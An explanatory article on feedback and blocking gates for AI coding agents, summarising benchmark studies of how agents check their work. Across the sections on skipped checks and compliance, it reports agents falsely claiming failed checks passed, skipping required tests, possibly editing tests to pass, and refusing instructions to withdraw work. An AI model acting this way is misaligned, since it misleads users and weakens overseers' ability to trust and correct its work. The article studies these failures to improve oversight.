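# Verification feedback and blocking gates for AI coding agents

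## What is the difference between feedback and a blocking gate?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it declares a programming task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Agents make mistakes, as programmers do. Programmers have long relied on test suites, compilers, linters (programs that flag suspicious or untidy code) and human reviewers to catch them. A check is anything that returns a verdict on a change.

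A developer can set up a check for an agent as *feedback* or as a *blocking gate*. With feedback, the check returns a result that the agent can see and is free to seek, act on or ignore. A blocking gate runs whether or not the agent chooses to run it, and a failure stops the action or keeps the work from being accepted. The same test suite can serve as either, depending on who controls it.

### How an agent works through a task

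Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex works through a task. The software sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request and some standing instructions. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as running a command, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One task can take hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool request.

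The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, runs its commands and controls when a session ends. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also counts validators and permission boundaries among its parts. Because the model only produces text and the harness turns that text into actions, the harness is one natural place to make a check compulsory.

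By default, a coding agent can stop without running the tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the steps the agent might take when asked to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model tends to do that last step, but the loop can end without it. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop usually ends when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven, including Codex, rely mainly on a similar loop of thinking, acting and observing that ends on a completion signal or when the budget runs out.

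In this invented example, a web shop has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text into a date. It reads "03/04/2026" the American way, as 4 March. British customers who type it mean 3 April, and one of them reports a bug. The agent changes the function to read the day first, runs a one-line command to confirm that "03/04/2026" now gives 3 April, and declares the task done. But an older part of the program, which imports statements from an American bank, calls the same function and needs the month first. It now files a payment of 4 March under 3 April. The agent missed this because the bug report didn't mention the importer and the agent didn't look for other callers.

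The broken importer is a regression, a fault in behaviour that worked before the change. Programmers guard against regressions with tests, small programs that run code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose the shop has a test that feeds the importer "03/25/2026" and expects 25 March. After the agent's change, that test fails because there is no month 25. The shop may also use continuous integration (CI), a server that builds and tests each proposed change outside the agent's session. With or without CI, the shop already has a way to catch the fault, but whether anyone uses it depends on how the shop has set up its checks.

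### Three questions about any check

Who starts the check? Who gives the verdict? What follows a failure?

The importer's test provides feedback when the agent chooses to run it and decides what to do about the result. It is a blocking gate when the CI server runs it on every proposed change and a failure prevents the change from being merged into the shop's repository. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, a harness can require the agent to stop and check its work, but let the agent judge whether the work passes. This step looks like a gate because it happens every time, but it can't block work the agent is satisfied with.

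The table orders the common arrangements from weakest to strongest by how little they leave to the agent.

| Arrangement | Who starts the check | Who gives the verdict | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in a context file | The agent, if it follows the line | A test, or the agent's own judgement | The agent decides |
| Reminder during the work | The agent, after a message from the harness | A test, or the agent's own judgement | The agent decides |
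| Check the agent may run | Usually the agent | The test suite, compiler or linter | The agent decides |
| Completion gate | The harness, when the agent tries to finish | The agent, or a script or separate model | Work resumes, sometimes only once |
| Hook that refuses an action | The harness or version-control system | A script | The action does not happen |
| CI check required for merging | A server outside the session | The project's test suite | The change stays out of the shared code |

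A context file is a text file of project instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent loads at the start of a session. The shop's file might contain the line "always run the full test suite before finishing". Anthropic tells Claude Code users that such instructions are advisory and warns that Claude ignores rules in a file that is too long. Rombaut similarly classifies an instruction to run tests as configuration, but a loop that runs them as part of the harness's architecture.

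Reminders repeat the request for verification at a better moment. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, a comparison of 17 verification designs, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the harness insert a reminder after a tool returned its results and before the model's next step. They did this because agents rarely checked their work as they went. Only 6.2% to 13.6% of the editing turns they detected led to a recognisable checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. These figures somewhat overstate the neglect, since a programmer may sensibly edit three files and test once, but they suggest that an agent left alone will often make one edit after another without checking.

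Both of these arrangements consist of words. A check the agent may run ranks above them because it adds a verdict from outside the model, though in practice a developer would use all three together. In its guidance, Anthropic counts as a check anything that returns a signal Claude can read, such as a test suite, a build's exit code, a linter, a script that compares output with a stored example, or a screenshot to compare with a design. Anthropic warns that without a check, Claude stops when the work looks done, because it has no other signal. In the date example, the agent did run a test, but it chose the test itself and aimed it at the case it had just fixed.

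Some harnesses run the checks themselves, so the model can't skip them. Aider, one of the agents in Rombaut's study, runs the linter and the tests after the model produces an edit, and sends any errors back to the model for a limited number of repair attempts. Because the attempts are limited, the loop can end with tests still failing, so this automatic feedback is not a gate on the result.

A completion gate reopens the work when the agent tries to finish. Whether it blocks anything depends on whether the agent or a script determines that the work passes. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) describes a harness that responds to the agent's first completion signal by requesting verification, then lets the next signal through. In the shop example, the agent would rerun its one-line command, see 3 April again and finish with the importer still broken. Anthropic's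 guidance describes a stricter version, in which a script runs when Claude tries to stop and holds the turn open until the check passes. This is a blocking gate because the script determines the result, although Claude Code overrides it after eight consecutive blocks.

That script is a hook, a command that the harness or the version-control system runs automatically at a fixed event. Other hooks run earlier and block a single action. One of Anthropic's examples blocks any write to a project's migrations folder. The shop could also set a hook that runs the whole test suite before each commit (the step that records a change in the project's history) and blocks the commit if a test fails.

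CI comes last because it runs outside the agent's session and protects the shared code, whoever wrote the change. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, once a project marks a check as required, a change must pass that check before anyone can merge it into the protected branch. However, a status of "skipped" or "neutral" also counts as a pass, and administrators are exempt by default.

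This ordering ranks control over the check, not the quality of the check. A merge rule built on three trivial tests will stop very little. Most gates also provide feedback. When the commit hook rejects the agent's change, the agent reads the error about month 25 and can repair the importer. An experiment that compares an agent behind a gate with an agent that has no check therefore measures the effects of blocking and feedback together, so the improvement can't be attributed to blocking alone.

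### How a fault escapes

An escaped fault is one still present in work that someone has accepted. The broken importer can escape in three ways.

- **The check never runs.** The agent confirms that "03/04/2026" gives 3 April and stops. The importer's test would have failed, but nothing ran it.
- **The check fails and the failure changes nothing.** The agent runs the suite and sees the importer's test fail. It decides that the failure has nothing to do with its change, or it tells the user that all tests pass.
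- **The check passes because it does not cover the fault.** Suppose the importer's test had used "05/05/2026". That is 5 May whichever number comes first. The test runs the right code, passes honestly, and the importer is still wrong for most other dates.

A blocking gate directly addresses only the first two problems. It runs the suite whatever the agent plans to do, so nobody can forget to run it. It also uses the suite's own result, so the agent's account of that result no longer matters. (Where there is no gate, Anthropic's guidance recommends asking Claude to show the command it ran and the output it got, which makes a false report easier to spot.) The gate doesn't help with the test that uses "05/05/2026", because the faulty change passes that test and the gate accepts it, as a diligent agent would.

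This limits what enforcement can achieve. Suppose 100 faults escape from a project: 25 because no one ran the check, 15 because the agent ignored a failure, and 60 because no test covered them. A perfect gate built on the same tests would stop at most 40. Catching the other 60 would require better tests or another kind of check, such as an independent review of the change by a separate model or person. These numbers are invented, but the value of a gate depends on the real proportions, which can change once the gate is in place. An agent that is allowed to edit the tests could change "03/25/2026" to "05/05/2026" in order to pass, and the gate would then miss a fault it would otherwise have caught.

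### How two benchmarks grade an agent's work

To count escaped faults, researchers need a measure that the agent cannot influence, so they use hidden tests, which the agent never sees. Hidden tests are neither feedback nor a gate, because the experimenter runs them after the agent has stopped and a failure affects only the score. Much of the evidence on checks comes from two benchmarks that use hidden tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

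*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each is a real issue, such as a bug report, that a human developer later resolved. Some problems were unfair. For example, a test for one problem in the machine-learning library scikit-learn required a warning with exact wording that the agent had no way of knowing. A gate built on such a test would produce false blocks, rejecting correct changes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 of the problems to filter out unfair ones. The screening removed 68.3%, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

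The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. It submits a patch, and the grader then runs two sets of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail before the human developer's fix and pass after it. They show whether the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the human fix. They show whether the patch has broken something else.

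A patch counts only if it passes every test in both sets. In the date example, a fail-to-pass test would give `parse_date` the text "03/04/2026" and expect 3 April, and the agent's patch would pass. The importer's test with "03/25/2026" would be a pass-to-pass test, which the patch would fail, so the grader would mark the problem unresolved. The official grading treats partial fixes, patches that cause regressions and missing patches alike, according to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026). The headline score therefore doesn't measure how often agents break working code, and researchers have to check the pass-to-pass results separately. Even those results are incomplete, because the pass-to-pass tests are a selection from the project's suite, as Epoch AI notes. If the selection leaves out the importer's test, the agent's patch counts as a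 success.

OpenAI helped build SWE-bench Verified but has since turned away from it. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a February 2026 OpenAI post titled *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Comparisons of the same agent with and without a check are still useful because both versions are run on the same tests, but the absolute percentages deserve caution.

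Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 hand-made tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration, security and data science. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible computing environment), a test suite and a reference solution. The agent works in the container through a command line. Harbor, the framework that runs the benchmark, copies the tests into the container, and a script runs them and records a reward. According to *RRSI* (2026), which used version 2.1, a task counts as solved only if its test suite passes after the agent stops.

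The tests in Terminal-Bench check the final state of the container, and the task format has no separate pass-to-pass set. An agent therefore scores zero whether it never finished the task or finished it but broke something the tests check. A higher Terminal-Bench score shows that agents completed more tasks, but it is weak evidence about regressions, which the pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench measure better.

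## Does giving an agent a way to check its work reduce errors?

Giving an agent a way to check its work can reduce errors if the check gives the correct result for the relevant behaviour. An incorrect result can leave the work worse than if there had been no check. Simply telling an agent to test more had little measurable benefit in the experiments described here, and may have done harm in one of them.

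### The case for feedback

A model that edits code without running it has to predict what the program will do. The prediction can be wrong because the correct change often depends on code the model hasn't read. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points to implementation details, callers and edge cases scattered across a project. Running the program lets the model observe what it does instead of predicting it.

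Tao and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python web framework. A function had to reject any `real_apps` value of the wrong type. The agent's first patch checked the type only if Python treated the value as true, so it missed empty lists, which Python treats as false. A test that expected an error in this case failed, and the agent changed the condition to cover every value except `None`. The failing test exposed a gap that a careful programmer might also have found by reading the code.

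Feedback also gives the agent a better basis for deciding when to stop. Without a runnable check, Claude stops when the work looks done. Anthropic warns users that they then become the verification loop, because a person has to notice every mistake. In its course material, Anthropic adds that feedback may otherwise come minutes later from CI, days later from a tester or weeks later from production. A check inside the session can expose the mistake while the agent still has the relevant files in context.

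In the setup the course material describes, the engineer wraps the checks in a single command that reports failure through its exit code, and gives the agent a measurable target, such as "All tests in test_status.py pass". For a bug, Claude first writes a test that reproduces it, and the engineer confirms that the test fails for the expected reason and commits it. Claude then fixes the code while a hook blocks edits to the test. For visual work, Claude compares a screenshot with the design and adjusts, usually for two or three rounds. Anthropic suggests tracking how many of the agent's changes pass CI on the first attempt, but gives no results of its own.

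InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, considers giving Claude a feedback loop the most important tip. He says it can improve the quality of the final result by a factor of two to three. For his own changes to claude.ai/code, Claude opens a browser, tests the interface and keeps going until the code works and the experience feels good.

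The figure came without data or a definition of quality, so it is best read as an experienced user's impression. The experiments below don't test it directly, because they vary which tests the agent has, who writes them, or what the agent's instructions say about testing, rather than whether the agent can run code.

### Telling the agent which tests to run

An agent can check its work with a project's existing tests, but a large project may have too many to run after every edit. If the agent runs only the tests nearest to the changed file, it can miss errors in code that depends on that file indirectly. In the web shop from the previous section, the test that catches the fault is for the bank importer, which the bug report doesn't mention.

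Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that works out which existing tests a change puts at risk. It reads every Python file in the project and builds a graph of which functions call one another, which files import one another and which tests exercise which code. It then scores each test by how closely it connects to the changed code:

score = 0.7 × weight for the type of connection + 0.3 × confidence in the link

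A test that calls the changed function directly has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, for a score of about 0.97. A test that reaches the function through a chain of one to three calls has a weight of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.56, for a score of about 0.66. The importer's test would fall in the second group, because it calls the importer, which calls `parse_date`. The researchers set these constants by judgement and later refined them. The agent sees only a text file that lists test files beside source files, and short instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

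Alonso and colleagues tested three set-ups on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The first used the agent's ordinary prompt. The second added instructions for test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes a test before the code that should pass it. The third added the map of existing tests. The agent used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model that they compressed to run on consumer hardware, and had up to 15 minutes per task. The researchers measured regressions with the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests.

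| Result on 100 tasks | Ordinary prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests checked | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Tests broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

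The map cut the share of broken tests by 70% from the baseline, while TDD instructions alone raised it by more than half. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions left less room for useful code in the small model's limited context and encouraged larger changes without showing the agent what those changes might break. Both are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

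The map did not reduce the share of patches that caused a regression. The number of such patches fell only from 26 at baseline to 25 with the map, and the agent also produced fewer patches overall, so the published rate rose from 30.2% to 33.3%, although 25 of 74 patches is 33.8%.

Of the 407 fewer broken tests, 390 came from two tasks where the baseline patch broke every test. Both tasks were from Astropy, an astronomy library. On one, the baseline patch broke 322 tests and the patch made with the map broke 12. On the other, the baseline patch broke 80 tests and the agent with the map submitted no patch.

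Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with severe regressions, including these two. Without those five, the share of broken tests is about 1.8% at baseline, 1.6% with TDD instructions and 1.7% with the map. This calculation is biased against the map because it excludes the tasks where the map could have helped most. Still, it shows that the result depends on a handful of patches, even though it is counted over thousands of tests. When a patch breaks every test, the most likely cause is that the code no longer loads, which running almost any of the tests would reveal.

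Empty patches are another concern because they break no tests but leave the bug unfixed. The agent submitted an empty patch on 26 tasks with the map, compared with 14 at baseline. Alonso and colleagues interpret the increase as the agent holding back when the map indicated a high risk. However, the agent with TDD instructions and no map submitted an empty patch on 25 tasks, so the instructions may explain the increase better than the map.

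A follow-up used a different small model and a different agent on 25 tasks. Resolved issues rose from six to eight, and neither version caused any regressions, but 25 tasks are too few to support firm conclusions. The researchers ran no significance tests in either phase and acknowledge that stronger models may not respond badly to TDD instructions.

### Asking the agent to write more tests

Stronger models don't seem to do worse in the same way, but they don't clearly do better either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first examined how six models behaved on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran in a simple agent whose prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the details to the model.

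Agents varied widely in how often they wrote new test files. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% and wrote them on 83.6%, while Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. A hard task gives an agent more reason to keep testing, so this difference doesn't mean that testing caused the failures.

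Many of these test files contained few checks. In the files Chen and colleagues analysed, all five models wrote more statements that print a value than assertions, which test whether a value is correct. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five assertions per task. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but the agent still has to judge whether the value is right.

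Chen and colleagues then reran the 500 tasks with changed prompts for four of the models. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent changed its habit as asked | Issues resolved before and after | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
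|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 and 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 and 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 and 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 and 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Token use changed much more. Kimi used 49.0% fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) when it stopped writing test files, and DeepSeek used 32.9% fewer. GPT-5.2 used 9.0% more input tokens and 19.8% more output tokens to reach the same total, though it solved 27 new issues and no longer solved 27 others.

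The experiment varied whether agents wrote new test files. Under either prompt, an agent could still run the project's existing tests or try a quick command of its own. The results therefore suggest that a self-written test file adds little for an agent that already has other ways to check its work, but they don't show that an agent would do as well with no feedback.

The results also do not rule out a modest benefit from writing tests. The interval for Kimi extends to a loss of 6.4 points, which many teams would care about. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it failed to solve 49 issues it had previously solved and solved 28 it had previously failed. This is only suggestive, because the agent's own behaviour determined which tasks were in that group. Chen and colleagues also ran each prompt only once per task, and some of the earlier runs used a slightly different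 version of the agent.

A request for "tests" doesn't specify a method, so more specific instructions might work better. Dan Luu tested this idea in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* in September 2026. He asked Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to implement the Zstandard compression format in Rust. According to Luu's earlier post on the same task, the agents worked from the format's published specification and could not access the internet or see the tests that would grade them.

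Luu compared 26 prompts. One gave no testing instructions, and another just added "Make no mistakes". Others named a technique, such as test-driven development or fuzzing (running a program on many random inputs), or a tool for proving properties of code. He also tried four skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load when they seem relevant. Each of the 30 conditions had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at very high effort, for a total of 4,800 runs. The main measure was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

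No instruction did much better than the others. The prompt with no testing instructions did well above average, while the one for test-driven development (TDD) did worse than average. Luu couldn't distinguish the results of "Make no mistakes" from those of giving no instructions. One of the skills raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort, without improving correctness. Luu found similar results when agents implemented the email protocol IMAP, with 40 runs per condition. He describes his recent write-ups as quick and rough, and warns against reading much into the exact order of the conditions.

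His examination of what the agents did is more informative than the ranking. They usually followed the letter of an instruction without getting the benefit of the technique:

- **TDD** produced about twice as many tests, but the agents were more likely to leave out the hard cases. One feature of the format splits data into four streams. Agents often tested it with four identical streams, which can't reveal whether the program has mixed them up.
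- **Differential testing** compares two implementations to see where they disagree. In 135 of 160 runs, agents did something of this kind, but the comparisons were mostly trivial. Where the technique might have caught a bug, the agents wrote the same thing twice, with the same bug in both.
- **Fuzzing** mostly fed the program random data that it rejected at once. In only 10 of 160 runs did the agents generate random inputs with a sensible structure, and half of those runs found real bugs.

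Correct and faulty code give the same answer on the four identical streams, just as they do in the shop's test that uses "05/05/2026". The next section covers tests like these, which pass even when the code is faulty.

Luu's own short skill scored highest. It asked agents to think of likely mistakes before writing the code and to choose a test that the mistaken version would fail, but agents often failed to do this. In one run, the agent identified the order of a stream of bits as a risk, then tested it with a sequence that reads the same in both directions, which could not reveal whether the order was reversed.

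Luu's agents also tested their work when he gave them no testing instructions, so his trial, like Chen and colleagues' experiment, provides little evidence about how agents perform with no tests at all. In a different setting, Zhang and colleagues compared 17 verification designs and did find gains from verification instructions and reminders, which a later section examines.

### Changing who writes the test

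The clearest evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who kept the repairing agent the same and changed the source of its tests. Their system, ExecCritic, uses one agent to write a test and another to repair the code. It works as follows:

1. The test-writing agent reads the issue and the original code. It writes a test without seeing any attempted repair.
2. The harness runs the test on the original code and accepts it only if it fails properly, rather than crashing or passing. The agent has up to five attempts.
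3. The repair agent writes a first patch without seeing the test's result.
4. The harness runs the test on the patch. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output and may revise the code up to five times, but it can't change the test.
5. When the test passes, the harness submits the patch. The repair agent may also submit a patch that fails if it thinks the test is wrong.

Because of that last option, the test is automatic feedback rather than a blocking gate. The benchmark's hidden tests then grade the submitted patch. If the test-writing agent never produces an acceptable test, the first patch is submitted unchanged and still counts in the results.

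With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in both roles, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 81.5% for the first patch to 85.7% after feedback. When the researchers instead used the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests, the share reached 89.7%. Those tests are also part of the grading, so no real project could supply them in advance, but the result gives an idea of how much a better test could add.

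These figures allow a rough comparison with Cherny's claim. An agent that already solves 81.5% of tasks can't double that share, so it is fairer to compare failure rates. Feedback from generated tests reduced failures from 18.5% to 14.3%, a factor of 1.3, and feedback from the benchmark's own tests reduced them to 10.3%, a factor of 1.8. Both are below a factor of two, but Cherny was describing different work and may have assumed a weaker starting point.

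A smaller model, Qwen-3.5-35B, performed worse when it received feedback from its own tests. Tao and colleagues then gave the same Qwen repair agent tests from other sources. They measured each test's reliability by checking whether it failed on the original code and passed on the human developer's fix.

| Who wrote the test | Reliable tests | Tasks solved by the Qwen repair agent | Change in percentage points |
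|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | – |
| Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | −3.9 |
| Qwen after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | +4.1 |
| The benchmark's own tests | All, by definition | 69.4% | +8.2 |

The agent solved more tasks when the tests were more reliable. Tao and colleagues found the same ranking after they also trained the repair agent, which solved 72.6% of tasks with tests from the trained Qwen model, 68.3% without a test and 64.6% with tests from the untrained model.

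The repair agent revises its first patch only if the test fails. The untrained model's tests could therefore lower the score only when a correct first patch failed them and the agent then revised it into an incorrect one.

Suppose the first patch in the web shop correctly reads customers' dates with the day first and leaves the bank importer alone. A test-writing agent misreads the bug report and writes a test that requires the importer to put the day first too. The harness accepts the test because it fails on the original code, but the test also fails on the correct patch. A repair agent that relies on this test will break the importer to pass it.

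The gains in this experiment came with extra computation for writing tests and revising patches, and the researchers didn't give the baseline agent an equal amount to use in another way. They averaged three repair runs per task but generated the tests only once, so the results don't show how much a fresh set of tests would change the score.

The benefit also depends on the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark on which GPT-5.6 scores lower, generated tests raised the share of tasks solved from 61.6% to only 62.3%, while the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that a test aimed at one behaviour covers less of what these tasks require. The typical Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified. The reliability of generated tests also varied by programming language. The trained Qwen model, which had practised only on Python,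 wrote reliable tests for 66.7% of the Rust tasks but only 2.4% of the Java tasks.

### What makes feedback useful

The property that best accounts for these differences is how well the check separates correct code from faulty code. Tao and colleagues turned this property into a number when they trained Qwen to write tests. They ran each test on several attempted repairs that the benchmark had already graded, and calculated its balanced accuracy:

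balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of incorrect patches that fail)

During training, a test earned a reward only if it failed on the original code and passed on the human fix, and the reward then rose with the test's balanced accuracy. A test that every patch passes, or that every patch fails, has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and gives the repair agent no useful information. Qwen's tests lowered the repair agent's results by 3.9 points before this training and raised them by 2.9 points after it, with the same agent and number of permitted revisions. This comparison is the best evidence that the quality of a test's verdict matters, and not just having one more test to run.

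The other experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it. Existing tests are usually good at detecting regressions, because they passed before the change and a human developer wrote them to protect particular behaviour. But they don't test for the new bug, which would explain why the map in Alonso and colleagues' experiment reduced the number of broken tests but didn't help the agent resolve more issues. Under the TDD instructions, a small model had to write its own tests, and Tao and colleagues found that a similar small model rarely wrote reliable ones. In Luu's trial, agents wrote more tests but didn't choose inputs on which a faulty program would give a wrong answer.

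This also limits how far a developer can rely on Anthropic's advice to write a failing test first. Tao and colleagues' harness accepted only tests that failed on the original code, yet the untrained Qwen model's tests still did more harm than good. A test can fail because the code is wrong or because the test itself is wrong, so the other half of the advice, confirming that the test fails for the expected reason, is more important. In the shop example, someone who knows that the bank is American would see at once that a test that requires the importer to read the day first is wrong.

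## How often do agents skip required checks or misreport them?

Coding agents often skip checks that a project requires, but the rate varies widely. In one experiment, the same agent ran a required check in 4% of runs with GPT-5.3-Codex and 92% with GPT-5.5. False reports about checks seem to be less common, but agents in one benchmark claimed in 8.3% of runs that a failed check had passed.

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the harness ran every test, so the repair agent couldn't skip one. Many projects rely on a written rule instead, like the web shop's "always run the full test suite before finishing". That rule would expose the broken importer only if the agent followed it and reported the result honestly.

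### Instructions in real projects

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied how well agents follow context files in public GitHub projects. They matched 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made in 268 projects. This let them compare each commit with the instructions in force at the time. They measured compliance as follows:

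1. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files. It kept 6,552 that were explicit, called for a concrete action and seemed possible to verify from the changed files.
2. For each of these, a second model wrote ten scripts to test for compliance, along with ten pairs of made-up commits. One commit in each pair followed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This left 4,123 instructions.
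3. The researchers ran each accepted script on the real commits that touched a relevant type of file. They found at least one such commit for 2,053 instructions.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

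This split is partly due to small samples. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and an instruction with a single commit can only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%. If agents had followed each instruction at random 60% of the time, only about 9% of instructions with five commits would have done so. Agents therefore don't seem to forget instructions at random, but usually keep breaking an instruction once they have broken it.

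Faulty scripts could produce a similar pattern, though. When one of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts, only 67 tested the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. Suppose the shop's context file asks for descriptive test names, "such as `test_importer_us_dates`". A faulty script might require that exact name and count every commit as a violation. Other scripts counted a commit as compliant unless they found evidence of a violation, which would overstate how often agents complied. Voria and colleagues couldn't determine the net effect of these errors, so 37.3% is only a rough estimate of the share of instructions that agents ignore.

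Agents' average compliance was 49.2% for testing instructions and 63.6% for instructions about how to write the code. No other difference between categories remained statistically significant when the comparison was limited to instructions with more evidence. Copilot averaged 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code also remained significant, but it was small and may reflect differences in what the projects asked of each agent.

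None of these figures shows how often agents ran the tests. The researchers excluded instructions such as "run the linter" because the changed files don't show whether the agent followed them. They could measure only testing instructions whose results appear in the project, such as which test framework to use. To find out whether an agent ran a check, researchers need a record of its commands.

### When a project requires a check

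*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) introduces RepoComplianceBench, a benchmark built from 106 issues in 49 open-source projects that have rules for AI contributions. Some of the rules ban AI contributions or require the agent to disclose that an AI did the work. Others reserve a step for a human or require certain checks before anyone submits a change. The researchers gave each agent an issue and a copy of the project, and tested it on one rule at a time.

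They varied how strongly they steered the agent towards the rule:

- **No steering:** The agent received the project as its maintainers had left it.
- **Reminder:** A sentence in the context file told the agent to comply with the project's policy on AI contributions, but not what the policy required.
- **Quotation:** The context file contained the rule itself, word for word.
- **Feedback:** If an unsteered agent finished its work and had broken the rule, it received one message that named the rule and asked it to fix the submission.

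For the rules that require checks, the results were as follows.

| Model | No steering | Reminder | Quotation | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | 8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 46% | 42% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 48% | 46% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 84% | 92% | 100% |

Each cell in the first three columns is based on 25 or 26 runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little. The last column includes both runs that complied from the start and runs that complied only after feedback.

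Neither the reminder nor the quotation clearly affected verification. Yang and colleagues' results support a benefit only for disclosure, although they write in their abstract that both helped. With the rule quoted in a file that the harness loads automatically, GPT-5.3-Codex still ran none of the required checks in 24 of 26 runs. When a message pointed out the omission, the model ran a check in all 27 cases.

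Unlike the quotation, the feedback message arrived after the agent had finished, addressed the agent directly, and named something the agent had failed to do. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. It also relied on a reviewer that already knew the agent had broken the rule. A harness could often detect this by searching the record of commands for the required check, but it could then also run the missing check itself.

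An agent counted as compliant if it ran any of the required checks, even if the check failed. The last column therefore shows that agents will run a check when someone points out that they haven't, but not whether their work then passed or whether they fixed the problems the check found.

The difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 is especially informative because both ran in the Codex harness. Quoting the rule barely changed either model's rate, so the rates seem to reflect each model's default behavior. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so these rates may not apply to its current models.

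Steering had different effects on the other rules. Quoting the rule raised truthful disclosure from 37% to 77% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5. No unsteered agent declined to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions, and even after a message told it to withdraw, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add to their work but resist instructions to undo it. Running a test suite adds to their work, which may explain why one message was enough to get agents to do it.

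### Finding a rule and following it

An agent can break a rule because it never read the rule. In Yang and colleagues' unsteered runs, agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 cases (3.5%). Agents that hadn't opened the file committed 242 of the 248 violations.

Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to show the agent the rules in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, covers the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They collected 823 mandatory rules from the projects' contributor documentation and had a language model write a small program to check compliance with each one. These programs examine both the finished work and the record of the agent's actions. Two human reviewers accepted about 87% of the programs they sampled.

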